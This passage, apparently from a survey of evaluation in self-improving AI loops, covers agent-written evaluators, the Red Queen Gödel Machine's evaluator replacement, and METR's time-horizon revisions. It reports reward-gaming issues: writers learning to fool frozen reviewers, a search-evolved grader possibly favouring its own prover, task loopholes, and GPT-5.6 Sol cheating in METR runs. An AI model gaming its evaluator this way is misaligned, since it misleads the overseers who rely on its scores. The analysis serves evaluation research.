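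The ninth agent, Fable 5, submitted an evaluator that used up the $120 budget after 20 of the 39 scores (13 models in three domains). Answers from two models, GPT-5.5 and Astra, cost about $52. GPT-5.5 was one of the four models available for pilots, so a full trial run would have exposed the problem. Zhang and colleagues left this evaluator out of the main ranking, but predictions from the table about a new attempt need to account for the one in nine that did not finish.

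Grok 4.7 searched for question weights that would reproduce the order and spacing of the published scores of the development models it had tested. The published co-work scores were close together, so the search put most of the weight on questions that all three models had passed. Six of the 20 co-work questions ended up with 93.9% of the weight.

The study measures this concentration with 1/Σwᵢ², where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Twenty equal weights would give 20, but the weights in Grok 4.7's evaluator give 6.8, so by this measure its 20 questions count as about seven. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra all scored 100% on Grok 4.7's evaluator and between 71% and 82% on Fable 5.1's.

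Zhang and colleagues then rescored the saved answers on the 12-model panel with equal weights. The overall Score of Grok 4.7's evaluator rose from 22.2 to 37.0, far above that of any submitted evaluator, while its pairwise agreement barely changed (76.1% to 76.0%). The agent had written useful questions but lost much of their value by fitting the weights to three models.

Some of DeepSeek V4 Pro's co-work questions gave away the answer. One asked for a letter count and supplied the required output, and another asked for a time conversion and included the converted time. Code can grade such questions easily, but almost every model passes them. DeepSeek V4 Pro had revised its questions during the pilots too, but still finished last of the eight on Score.

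A pilot on a few models is a good way to find unclear questions, but it is much less reliable for detecting scoring weights that suit only those models, or costs that appear only when the whole panel is tested.

### Can agents propose the tests?

These results support letting agents draft questions if somebody else checks the whole evaluator before a study depends on it. Much of that checking takes little effort. Adding up the weights, counting truncated answers and multiplying the cost of one model by 13 would have caught three of the four defects.

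People may contribute more by deciding what the test should measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build difficult benchmarks for AI research agents, with ten rounds of revision and no existing benchmark to match. The researchers looked for low scores from the models that attempted the tasks, and used a language model to review whether the tasks were valid and feasible.

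Without human direction, the agent's best version of the benchmark was too easy, with the three test models scoring 90, 84 and 80 out of 100. A one-sentence instruction to build a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers gave almost the same scores. When a person wrote a detailed specification and chose the source material, the scores fell to 43.5, 51.2 and 39.1. The undirected result comes from a single run on a topic the agent chose, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

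Sound tasks could not be distinguished from flawed ones by scores alone. In one version, the files supplied to the models contained the answers, and the resulting near-perfect scores looked like those of an easy benchmark. Impossible tasks can similarly be mistaken for hard ones. At one point the loop rejected its hardest version so far because the reviewer judged it infeasible. The reviewer was the same model that had designed the tasks, so it could miss the same flaws it had missed as the designer.

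The strongest model does not necessarily write the best test. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write about 16,700 questions and directly checked how many were broken and whether the rest separated strong models from weak ones. Across the six main designer models, 3.5% to 14.1% of questions were broken, and designers with more broken questions also tended to write questions that separated models less well. Skill at answering questions was only loosely related to skill at designing them (a rank correlation of about 0.37, from a small group of models).

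Zheng and colleagues also checked whether models did better on questions written by models from their own family, and found that the effects were usually modest. This is mildly reassuring for EvalResearchBench, where Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each designed an evaluator and were also on the sealed panel.

Each EvalResearchBench agent ran only once. A second run could have produced different questions and another ranking, so the design cannot show whether an agent ranked higher through skill or luck. The choice of questions alone affects the Score, which had a standard deviation of 3.7 points when Zhang and colleagues drew random sets of 60 questions from Astra's 112. That is several times the gap between the top four evaluators. Some agents worked in Codex and others in Claude Code, so the comparison also does not separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

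The larger limitation is that the study judges quality only by agreement with existing benchmarks, which have faults of their own. One of the sealed targets is SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 of its 500 problems. An OpenAI model had often failed all 138, and the audit found material flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some of these problems have tests that reject correct solutions. If an agent wrote fairer tests of the same skill, their results could therefore agree less with the target.

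The panel also makes the task easier because its models range from fairly small open ones to Astra. A self-improvement loop has to distinguish much closer systems, for example an incumbent that fixes 40 bugs and a candidate that fixes 43. Getting 75% of pairs right across the panel does not show that an evaluator could do that. In addition, no system was trying to raise its score on these evaluators. A loop that used Grok 4.7's co-work score as its development signal could get most of the available points by learning six questions.

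## Replacing the evaluator during a run: the Red Queen Gödel Machine

Once every candidate passes a frozen evaluator, its scores no longer help a loop choose between them. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces its evaluator several times during a run and discards the scores that depended on the old one. The name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

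### The case against a permanently fixed test

In a blog post of July 2026, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that a self-improving agent can get only as good as the test that scores it. The loop keeps whichever version scores higher, and once an agent passes everything, no later version can score higher. One of their control runs improved an agent that writes scientific papers, using a reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the agent's validation papers, though only half of the human papers in the study's sample had been accepted. The agent had probably not become that good, and the reviewer's decisions no longer distinguished one version of it from another.

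Their other argument concerns tasks that have no benchmark. Unit tests can check code, but no script can mark a new scientific paper or an original proof. But researchers can use existing human decisions on papers and human grades for proofs to measure how good a reviewer is, even when they cannot measure the writer directly. A reviewer that does better against those human labels can then score the writer's work.

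The first argument is strongest for tests that agents have nearly mastered. It is weaker for Polyglot, where the best agents in the study pass about 72% of held-out tasks and still have plenty of room to improve. The blog post acknowledges that changing the evaluator creates a new problem, since a higher score means little if the standard can change without limit. To address this, the system chooses new evaluators by their performance on a fixed set of labels, which serves as a fixed test for the reviewer.

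### Epochs and anchors

Each entry in the system's archive is a workspace that holds the code and prompts for several agents, such as a paper writer and a paper reviewer. It also holds a meta-agent, the proposer, which edits a copy of the workspace to make a new one. The system chooses which workspace to edit based on the pooled results of each workspace and its descendants, much as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does.

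Iacob and colleagues call their method *controlled utility evolution*, where "utility" is the score that the search optimizes. They divide the run into epochs. At the start of each epoch, the system freezes a copy of one reviewer. This copy accepts or rejects the papers of every writer in the archive until the epoch ends, while the reviewers in the archive keep changing. All writer scores within an epoch therefore come from one evaluator version, unless the company hosting the underlying model updates it.

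Meanwhile, the search tests the archive's reviewers on an anchor, which in this case is a set of human-written papers with known decisions. The anchor for proof graders is a set of human-graded proofs, and the anchor for code reviewers is a set of patches with known verdicts. At scheduled checkpoints, the search uses the anchor to compare the frozen reviewer with other reviewers from the archive. The best one becomes the frozen reviewer for the next epoch. If there is a tie, the current reviewer stays.

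The competition uses a cautious score instead of raw accuracy. For a reviewer with S right answers and F wrong ones, the score is the 5% quantile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. If all accuracies were equally likely beforehand, the reviewer's true accuracy exceeds this score with 95% probability. A reviewer that gets 9 of 10 papers right scores 0.64, while one that gets 80 of 100 right scores 0.73 and wins. The rule requires no minimum margin, so when two reviewers are tested on the same number of papers, one extra correct answer is enough to win.

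How bad can the choice be? Let Q(e) be evaluator e's true accuracy on the anchor and b(e) its cautious score, and suppose that the two never differ by more than η. If ê is the evaluator with the highest score and e* the one with the highest true accuracy, then

Q(ê) ≥ b(ê) − η ≥ b(e*) − η ≥ Q(e*) − 2η.

The middle step holds because ê has the highest score, and each of the other two steps allows an error of up to η. The incumbent is one of the candidates, so a replacement cannot lower accuracy on the anchor by more than 2η.

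Replacing the evaluator can still lower its true accuracy. If η is 3 points, an incumbent with a true accuracy of 80% might score 77% and lose to a challenger with a true accuracy of 75% that scored 78%. If the system tested every candidate on the whole anchor and compared exact accuracies, each replacement would raise accuracy on the anchor, and an anchor of N equally weighted items would allow at most N replacements. Even then, the improvement would be guaranteed only on the anchor's own items.

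### What a replacement erases

Every record in the archive lists the workspace, the agent's role, the task, the result and any evaluator version that affected the result. When a new reviewer replaces an old one, the system removes the records that depended on the old reviewer and recomputes its rankings from the rest. Iacob and colleagues call this *selective erasure*. The papers and logs can stay on disk.

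Suppose an archive holds three workspaces, A, B and C, and ranks each by the average of its writer's and reviewer's success rates. A's reviewer is the frozen evaluator in the first epoch.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's correct answers on the anchor | 13 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Writer's papers accepted by A's reviewer | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average in the first epoch | 62.5% | 80% | 65% |
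| Writer's papers accepted by C's reviewer | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Average in the second epoch | 52.5% | 50% | 62.5% |

At the checkpoint, C's reviewer has the best anchor score, so it replaces A's. The system erases the 60 writer records in the second row and keeps the 60 anchor records in the first, because those never depended on the frozen reviewer. As the search returns to each workspace, C's reviewer judges newly generated papers, and the results fill the fourth row. B falls from first place to last because its writer's papers scored well mainly with the old reviewer.

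If the system had kept the old records, B's writer would have 24 acceptances out of 40 and an overall average of 65%, just ahead of C's 63.75%. The search would then continue to favour B because of verdicts that the new reviewer never gave.

In a control run that kept its old records, the order of the archive hardly changed after each replacement of the evaluator. The rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or more, whereas with erasure it settled well below 1. The blog post calls erasure the most important step. Erasure clearly affects which workspaces the search favours, but there is little evidence that it produces better final agents. In the paper experiments, the best reviewer reached 95.0% on the anchor with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of about 10 points.

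Erasure also makes the search repeat work. If the system could replace its evaluator after every test, the repeated work could grow with the square of the budget, so each checkpoint comes ρ times later than the one before. A checkpoint after c evaluations can affect at most c records. Adding up this geometric series for a budget of B evaluations gives a total of at most

ρB / (ρ − 1).

The main runs have ρ = 2, so the limit is 2B. Most have a budget of 12,288 evaluations, with checkpoints after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192. Replacing the evaluator at every checkpoint would affect at most 16,383 records, below the limit of 24,576. Replacing it every 100 evaluations could affect about 750,000. The drawback of the doubling schedule is that the evaluator cannot be replaced in the last third of the run, even if the writers have learned to fool it.

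### Which scores are comparable across epochs

In the worked example, the best average falls from 80% to 62.5% although no workspace got worse. The study's search curves drop in the same way when the evaluator is replaced, then climb again. With METR's time horizon, a later case, it is also hard to tell how much of a change in the curve comes from the system and how much from the evaluator.

Scores tied to a fixed reference, such as a reviewer's accuracy on the labelled papers or a coder's pass rate on a fixed set of tests, remain comparable from the first epoch to the last. A writer's acceptance rate or a prover's marks, however, depend on which evaluator was frozen at the time. Chen and colleagues note in their census that the fixed reference makes successive evaluators comparable, but not the outputs they grade.

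Such a comparison could be misleading. In the control run with the fixed reviewer, the writer finished with 100% acceptance, compared with 90% in the run with replacements, but the fixed reviewer judged only 78% of the anchor correctly. Iacob and colleagues therefore compare writers only after the search, by rescoring saved versions with a single panel of reviewers.

A replacement evaluator also need not make the test harder, although the blog post describes a bar that keeps rising. The anchor rewards accuracy, and an overly strict reviewer can gain accuracy by being more lenient. The code reviewers promoted in the Polyglot run may well be better, but they are not obviously stricter. The first had instructions to pass a patch when the evidence was balanced, and later ones had instructions not to object to style alone or invent problems that the patch does not show.

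### An adversarial pool changes the criterion

The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator baseline accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. An anchor made only of human papers cannot correct this, so Iacob and colleagues added a pool. Whenever a reviewer loses its place, the AI-written papers that it accepted go into the pool, and the next reviewers also earn credit for rejecting them. The replacement score becomes

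Q_P = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r_P/4,

where p₊ is accuracy on human papers that deserve acceptance, p₋ is accuracy on human papers that deserve rejection, and r_P is the share of the pool that the reviewer rejects.

With a pool, a challenger can replace the current reviewer despite doing worse on the anchor. For example, a reviewer with p₊ = 0.86, p₋ = 0.84 and r_P = 0.20 averages 85% on human papers and has a Q_P of 0.69. A challenger with p₊ = 0.76, p₋ = 0.84 and r_P = 0.80 averages only 80% on human papers but replaces the first reviewer because its Q_P is 0.79.

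This weakens the guarantee. The new reviewer's score under the new criterion can be as much as 2η + δ below the old reviewer's score under the old criterion, where δ is the largest change the new pool makes to any reviewer's score. The pool accounts for a quarter of the score, so δ could be as large as 25 points.

In the actual run, the selected reviewer's accuracy on held-out human papers fell from 84% to 80% after the pool was added, and its acceptance rate fell from 42% to 32%. It accepted 29% to 31% of the papers by the system's own writers, which is why Iacob and colleagues describe it as equally stringent on human and machine work. But it accepted only 10% of the baseline writer's papers, so the similarity in acceptance rates depends on which writer produced the papers.

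No human expert judged the AI-written papers, so nobody knows the right acceptance rate. If the previous reviewer accepted one of these papers, the pool treats it as one that deserved rejection, though some may have been sound.

### Who may see which data

Iacob and colleagues divide the labelled data and coding tasks into training, validation and test sets. DeepSWE, the newer of their two coding benchmarks, consists of long software-engineering tasks.

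| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot tasks | 10 | 49 | 166 |
| DeepSWE tasks | 28 | 57 | 28 |
| Human papers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Human-graded proofs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Use | Ideas for edits | Choosing workspaces and evaluators | Final report |

The meta-agent may read training results, along with the code changes and transcripts of the workspace's ancestors. It never sees validation results, although these guide the search. The test set serves as the audit because neither the meta-agent nor the search uses it. Writers and provers create new material during the search, so the system separates the papers and proofs that inform edits from those that count towards selection.

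DeepSWE has no official split, so the researchers made one. They assigned each code repository to only one set so that an agent would not see a test codebase during the search. They also balanced the sets for difficulty using other models' recorded failures. The code reviewer sees the task description, the patch and the original repository, but not the benchmark's tests or reference solution.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses the same anchor labels to decide each evaluator replacement, much as SEAL reuses its hidden instances. REUSE, the case after next, addresses this problem directly.

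### The coding results

The baseline throughout is HGM-H, which combines the Huxley-Gödel search with an editable meta-agent and keeps its evaluator fixed. On DeepSWE's 28 test tasks, the Red Queen coder passed 23 (82.1%) and the HGM-H coder passed 21 (75.0%), both running GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The gap was also two tasks at medium effort, and one at high effort. The Red Queen search used about 37% more tokens than the HGM-H search to find its winning coder.

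Better code review probably doesn't explain the DeepSWE gain. The system replaced its reviewer three times before it produced the winning coder, and the anchor score rose each time. But when Iacob and colleagues checked the reviewers' verdicts against the test results, they found that every reviewer before the last had accepted more than 80% of the failing patches, which gave the search almost no signal. The last reviewer did separate good patches from bad, accepting 35% of passing patches and 21% of failing ones, but the system adopted it only after producing the winning coder. The gain may have come from code that the coder and reviewer share, or from luck.

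On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, or 119 and 116 of 166 tasks. With one search per method, a three-task difference could easily be due to chance. The Red Queen run used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the baseline, because a reviewer can judge a patch with a single call, while testing a coding agent requires running it through a whole task. It is unknown whether a second pair of runs would show the same reduction.

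### Writers and provers

For paper writing, each system's best writer produced 100 papers, and four AI reviewers judged all of them. On average, the reviewers accepted 40.5% of the Red Queen writer's papers and 21.8% of the HGM-H writer's. The Red Queen search had used about five times as many tokens as the HGM-H search when it produced its best writer, but a Red Queen writer taken after nearly the same number of tokens as the HGM-H writer reached 38.8%.

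The Red Queen search itself produced one of the four reviewers. Excluding that reviewer changes the averages only slightly, to 43.7% and 25.7%. The writer result is the strongest in the study because the three remaining reviewers, which come from other systems, all prefer the new writer.

The quality of the papers is harder to judge. The four reviewers' acceptance rates for the same writer's papers ranged from 5% to 86%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are included. All four also run on GPT-5.5, the model that the writers use. Their instructions differ, but they may share the model's preferences, and the SEAL case showed how shared grader bias can be mistaken for improvement.

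Removing the system's own grader from the panel changes the proof results much more. Three AI graders scored proofs of 20 olympiad problems on a scale from 0 to 7. The best Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for IMO25 (a human-designed pipeline for olympiad problems) and 3.73 for HGM-H. Without the Red Queen grader, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and IMO25 averaged 4.08. Chen and colleagues highlight this result in their census, noting that the evolved prover matches the human-engineered baseline but does not exceed it.

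The averages imply that the Red Queen grader gave its own system's prover about 4.9 and IMO25 about 4.1. It gave full marks to 60% of the evolved prover's proofs, while the other two graders gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three graders gave full marks to 55% of IMO25's proofs.

The Red Queen grader may give higher marks because it recognises good work that the other two graders miss. It was the most accurate of the three on the proofs that people had graded, and one of its later edits made it credit correct proofs that are terse or differ from the reference solution. But it may equally have shaped the prover to write proofs that it marks highly, and only human graders could settle which explanation is right.

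With 20 problems, the standard error of each average is about 0.4, so even the original lead over IMO25 was small. Matching IMO25 is still a respectable result for a system that started with single-call prompts and no olympiad-specific procedure. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting panel scores both with and without the system's own evaluator, as Iacob and colleagues do here. The score without it is the better reference, because a panel that includes an evaluator produced by the search cannot be entirely fixed in advance.

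### Does replacing the evaluator help?

The comparison with HGM-H changes several things at once. The proof experiments test evaluator replacement more directly, with a smaller budget and a different model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. The full method's prover averaged 3.60, against 2.64 without evaluator replacement and 3.14 without the adversarial pool. In another control, the prover and grader evolved together while the evaluator used in the search stayed fixed, and the prover averaged 3.05. These averages favour replacing the evaluator, but their 95% intervals are each about two points wide and overlap heavily.

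Among the graders, the full method agreed with human grades on 67.3% of proofs. The two controls that never replaced their evaluator reached 56.0% and 65.7%. The better control was within two points of the full method, and the two controls were nearly ten points apart, so a single run of each is weak evidence of how much replacement contributed. In the blog post, Iacob and colleagues call these early results from short searches and say they have not yet tested their main premise, that the benefit compounds over a longer series of epochs.

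The anchor's labels also limit the evaluators. If the labels are biased, the evaluators that score best on them can learn the bias, and even good labels, which keep evaluators accurate, tie them to distinctions the labels already contain. Iacob and colleagues expect further progress to come from objectives added to the anchor, such as the adversarial pool. Each added objective needs separate justification, because the anchor alone can't show whether that objective is a good one.

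When a task already has a usable test, a self-improvement loop can adapt its feedback without changing the test. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, which keeps a changing list of behavioural faults to work on. In each round, a model checks the agent's logs against the list without being shown which attempts succeeded. The system then ranks the faults by how well they account for current failures and uses up to ten of them to guide its edits. A candidate replaces the current version only if it scores more than five points higher on a fixed set of validation tasks, so the system doesn't have to erase old scores when the list changes.

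Across five kinds of task, RuHarness averaged 53.7% on held-out tasks with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method. With a weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the averages were 38.0% and 32.7%. RuHarness needs a grader that can already score the tasks, and the paper writer and the prover had no such grader.

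## Progress curves when the measure is revised: METR's time horizon

Public measures of AI progress also change their evaluators, and readers compare scores obtained years apart. The best-known example is the *time horizon* of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives an AI agent a suite of mostly software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each. It then fits a curve to the agent's results that shows the chance of success falling as the human time increases. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve puts the chance of success at 50%.

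A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. On tasks they can do, agents are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that lists its current estimates. The fitted chance of success at a task that takes a person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the curve predicts success on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. A horizon can therefore change because of this calculation, as well as because of the tasks, the grading or the harness.

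### From 170 tasks to 228

METR's original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. On it, the time horizons of the leading models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or the human time of 53 others. The removed and changed tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let an agent score without doing the work. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. METR also moved from its own harness, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops.

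| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models are the same in both columns. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes because METR measured it again with different tasks and a different harness.

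On the new suite, the estimated time horizons of the old models fell and those of the recent ones rose, so the curve became steeper. Opus 4.5's horizon is 91 times as long as that of the first GPT-4 on the new suite, up from 54 times on the original. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity. It considers the change worthwhile, and the estimates for strong models became tighter. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But the revision cut one model's score by 57% and raised another's by 55%, so no single factor can convert old scores into new ones.

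Only 14 of the 33 models on the old chart have a new estimate. Of the rest, some were no longer available, some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold. METR says it therefore cannot directly compare the two versions' growth rates over the whole period.

As a substitute, METR stitched together a curve from the old scores of those three GPT models and the new scores of later ones. Its doubling time is 196 days, the same as the original curve's. This match provides only limited reassurance, because both curves share the same three oldest points, which have a large influence on the slope. The stitched curve also mixes three evaluator versions, because METR ran an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks in the old harness before those models became unavailable.

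### A correction to the calculation

In March 2026, METR changed the statistics but not the tasks. Its fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. According to METR's post on its modelling choices (METR, 2026), this tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Correcting this cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The January figures in the table, including the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

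The post also tests other reasonable choices, using Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes. In one test, the researcher changed the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell to about nine hours, even though the new record was strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

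Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few public machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

All these values lie within Opus 4.6's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. In a January note by a co-author of the original study, METR (2026) had already warned that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements.

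### Horizons longer than the tasks

By then the strongest models could do most of the suite. METR (2026) described even the enlarged version as nearly saturated in its progress report for February, and in May it added a warning to the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so it provides little data on the task length at which a very strong model's success rate falls.

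METR's June 2026 time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol varies by a factor of at least 24, depending on how attempts in which the model cheated are scored. The horizon is 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR does not consider these figures robust. The scoring rule makes little difference for a model that rarely cheats. METR usually flags suspicious runs with software and by hand, then has several people decide whether to rescore them.

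METR published another revision in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

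In one of the tasks that call for judgement, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. This result is less favourable than that of EvalResearchBench, which compared agents' evaluators with existing benchmarks. Charting horizons from the November tasks alongside those from Time Horizon 1.1 requires models measured on both.

### Separating the system from the evaluator

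A reader who subtracts an old model's score on an old chart from a new model's score on a new chart gets a *joined gain*, which combines two changes:

joined gain = system change under a fixed evaluator + evaluator change on a fixed system.

In the running example, the coding agent's developers might repair some faulty unit tests and then score the saved original agent and the latest agent on both the old and the repaired tests.

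| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 40 | 52 |
| New system | 43 | 56 |

The joined gain is 56 − 40 = 16 points. Under version 1, the new system scores 3 points higher than the old one, and moving the new system to version 2 adds 13. If the developers change the evaluator first, the old system gains 12 points, and the new system scores 4 points higher than the old one under version 2. The change of system therefore accounts for 3 or 4 of the 16 points, depending on which change comes first.

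The split depends on the order because the repair helped the new agent slightly more than the old one. The old tests had wrongly rejected 12 of the old agent's fixes and 13 of the new agent's. The one-point difference (56 − 52 − 43 + 40) comes from combining the new agent with the new evaluator. If a revision adds the same number of points to every agent's score, the order makes no difference.

A study could divide the extra point equally and report a gain of 3.5, but reporting all four scores would be more informative. If version 1 was faulty, 4 is the better estimate of the improvement because both scores used to calculate it come from working tests. If version 2 simply covers other tasks, and the researchers had promised to judge the agent by version 1, the gain is 3.

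METR's revision shows how combining results from two versions of a measure can overstate progress. Horizons grow by multiplication, so the comparisons here use ratios rather than differences. Someone who took GPT-5's horizon from the old chart (138 minutes) and Opus 4.5's from the new one (320 minutes) would conclude that the horizon had become 2.3 times as long. Comparing both models on the same suite gives a smaller ratio, 2.1 on the old suite and 1.5 on the new one. All these estimates have wide confidence intervals, so the difference between 2.1 and 1.5 may be partly due to chance.

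METR also measured o3 with every combination of suite and harness. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered its horizon from 94 minutes to 78 on the original tasks, but raised it slightly, from 116 to 119, on the new ones. METR's tests suggest that the drop on the original tasks was not due to chance alone, and that o3 performed somewhat better with Vivaria's scaffold.

For Opus 4.5, METR published results for three of the four combinations of harness and task set. Changing only the harness lowered the horizon by 19 minutes, from 289 to 270, and the new tasks then raised it by 50, to 320. Measuring the effects with the tasks changed first would require a run on the new tasks in Vivaria, the old harness.

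If a team revises its evaluator five times and each revision adds two points to every system's score, the curve rises by 10 points with no improvement in the agent, even if each revision was sensible on its own. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) calls changes in the judging criteria *evaluator drift*. It distinguishes this from the harm done by a fixed but biased evaluator, such as one that always scores long explanations higher.

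Drift is a particular concern when the self-improvement loop can revise its own criteria. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that higher scores may then reflect a change in what the loop measures. To support a claim that gains accumulate from round to round, researchers therefore need to score every retained round on one fixed audit set, as Chen and colleagues state in their reporting standard.

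### Corrected problems, two harnesses and a composite index

Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025, on the original 50 problems, and 97.6% in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was tested on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI had introduced the corrected set in June 2026, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026).

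The correction cannot explain most of this rise. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems and the 2025 model had solved all of them, it would have scored only around half. The correction would matter much more when comparing two models whose scores are a few points apart.

On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The foundation compares the lower score with those of other models. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July, so the like-for-like gain was about 32 points, while comparing that earlier score with the second harness's result gives a gain of about 70 points.

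Some of those extra 37 points could reasonably count as agent improvement, because if a self-improving agent wrote its own context-management code, that code would be part of the agent. Researchers need to decide before a study starts which code belongs to the agent and which to the harness. Otherwise the loop can gain points by moving work between the two.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one number, so replacing one benchmark can change every model's total. If a model scores 95, 60 and 40 on three equally weighted tests, its index is 65. If the maintainers replace the first test with a harder one on which the model scores 20, its index falls to 40. Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of its index on 7 September 2026, when the two leading models scored 53. By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. A reader can treat the five-point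 rise as progress only if both scores come from the same version.

### When neither the agent nor the evaluator changes

Scores can also change when neither the agent nor the test has changed. *Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that try to improve by studying records of their own work, and repeatedly tests each one on 40 held-out tasks. One agent solved 8 of the 40 office tasks (20.0%) in one round and 17 (42.5%) in the next, even though its version had not changed. The researchers had set the model's temperature to 0, which is supposed to minimise randomness, but the hosted model still did not give the same output every time.

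That jump is an extreme case among many rescorings. To measure how much scores normally vary, the study scores unchanging control agents four times each. The difference between a control's highest and lowest scores is its *noise band*. With DeepSeek v4 Pro, the bands reached 17.5 points on office tasks and 12.5 on coding tasks.

Li and colleagues then subtract the control's change from the improving agent's change and compare the result, the *paired excess*, with the band. In one coding run, the agent gained 7.5 points and its control lost 7.5, so the excess was 15 points, while the band was 7.5. The excess was larger than the band in seven of nine coding runs with DeepSeek and in three of the fifteen comparable runs with the other two models, GLM and MiniMax.

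The band is only a rough guide. If all the scores vary independently with the same, roughly normal noise, an agent that has not improved will still exceed its band about one time in six. Seven of the nine runs exceeded theirs, which is well above that rate, although the nine runs share only three controls. The band also tends to widen as researchers add scores. Two more scores for one office control widened its band from 7.5 points to 12.5, so a study should report the number of control scores, and preferably every score.

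In the worked example, the system's 3 or 4 points could easily be noise unless the developers repeat the runs. When only the grader has changed, they can avoid new noise by regrading saved answers. METR's March correction similarly recalculated horizons from existing results. New tasks or a new harness require the agents to run again.

### An evaluator log

METR publishes much of what a reader needs to follow its revisions. Its page shows both versions of the curve, links to the raw data and analysis code, and has a dated list of updates. The 3 March entry mentions the statistical mistake but not the size of its effect, which is given in the separate post.

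For systems that can change their own evaluators, Gong and colleagues say that researchers must track those changes as part of the system's configuration. A self-improvement study could keep one log entry for each evaluator version. The entry for the repaired unit tests might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, replacing 1 after round 50 | Every reported score carries this number |
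| Hash of the tasks | 9f3c…, unchanged | Confirms that the 100 bug reports are the same |
| Hash of the grader | 41d0…, previously b7e2… | Reveals any edit to the unit tests |
| Judge model | None | A hosted judge may change under the same name |
| Harness | Release 1.8; crashed runs count as failures | Setup and retry rules affect the score |
| Budget | One attempt and 20 minutes per task | More attempts or time can look like a better agent |
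| Reason | Tests rejected correct fixes | Readers can judge whether the change was justified |
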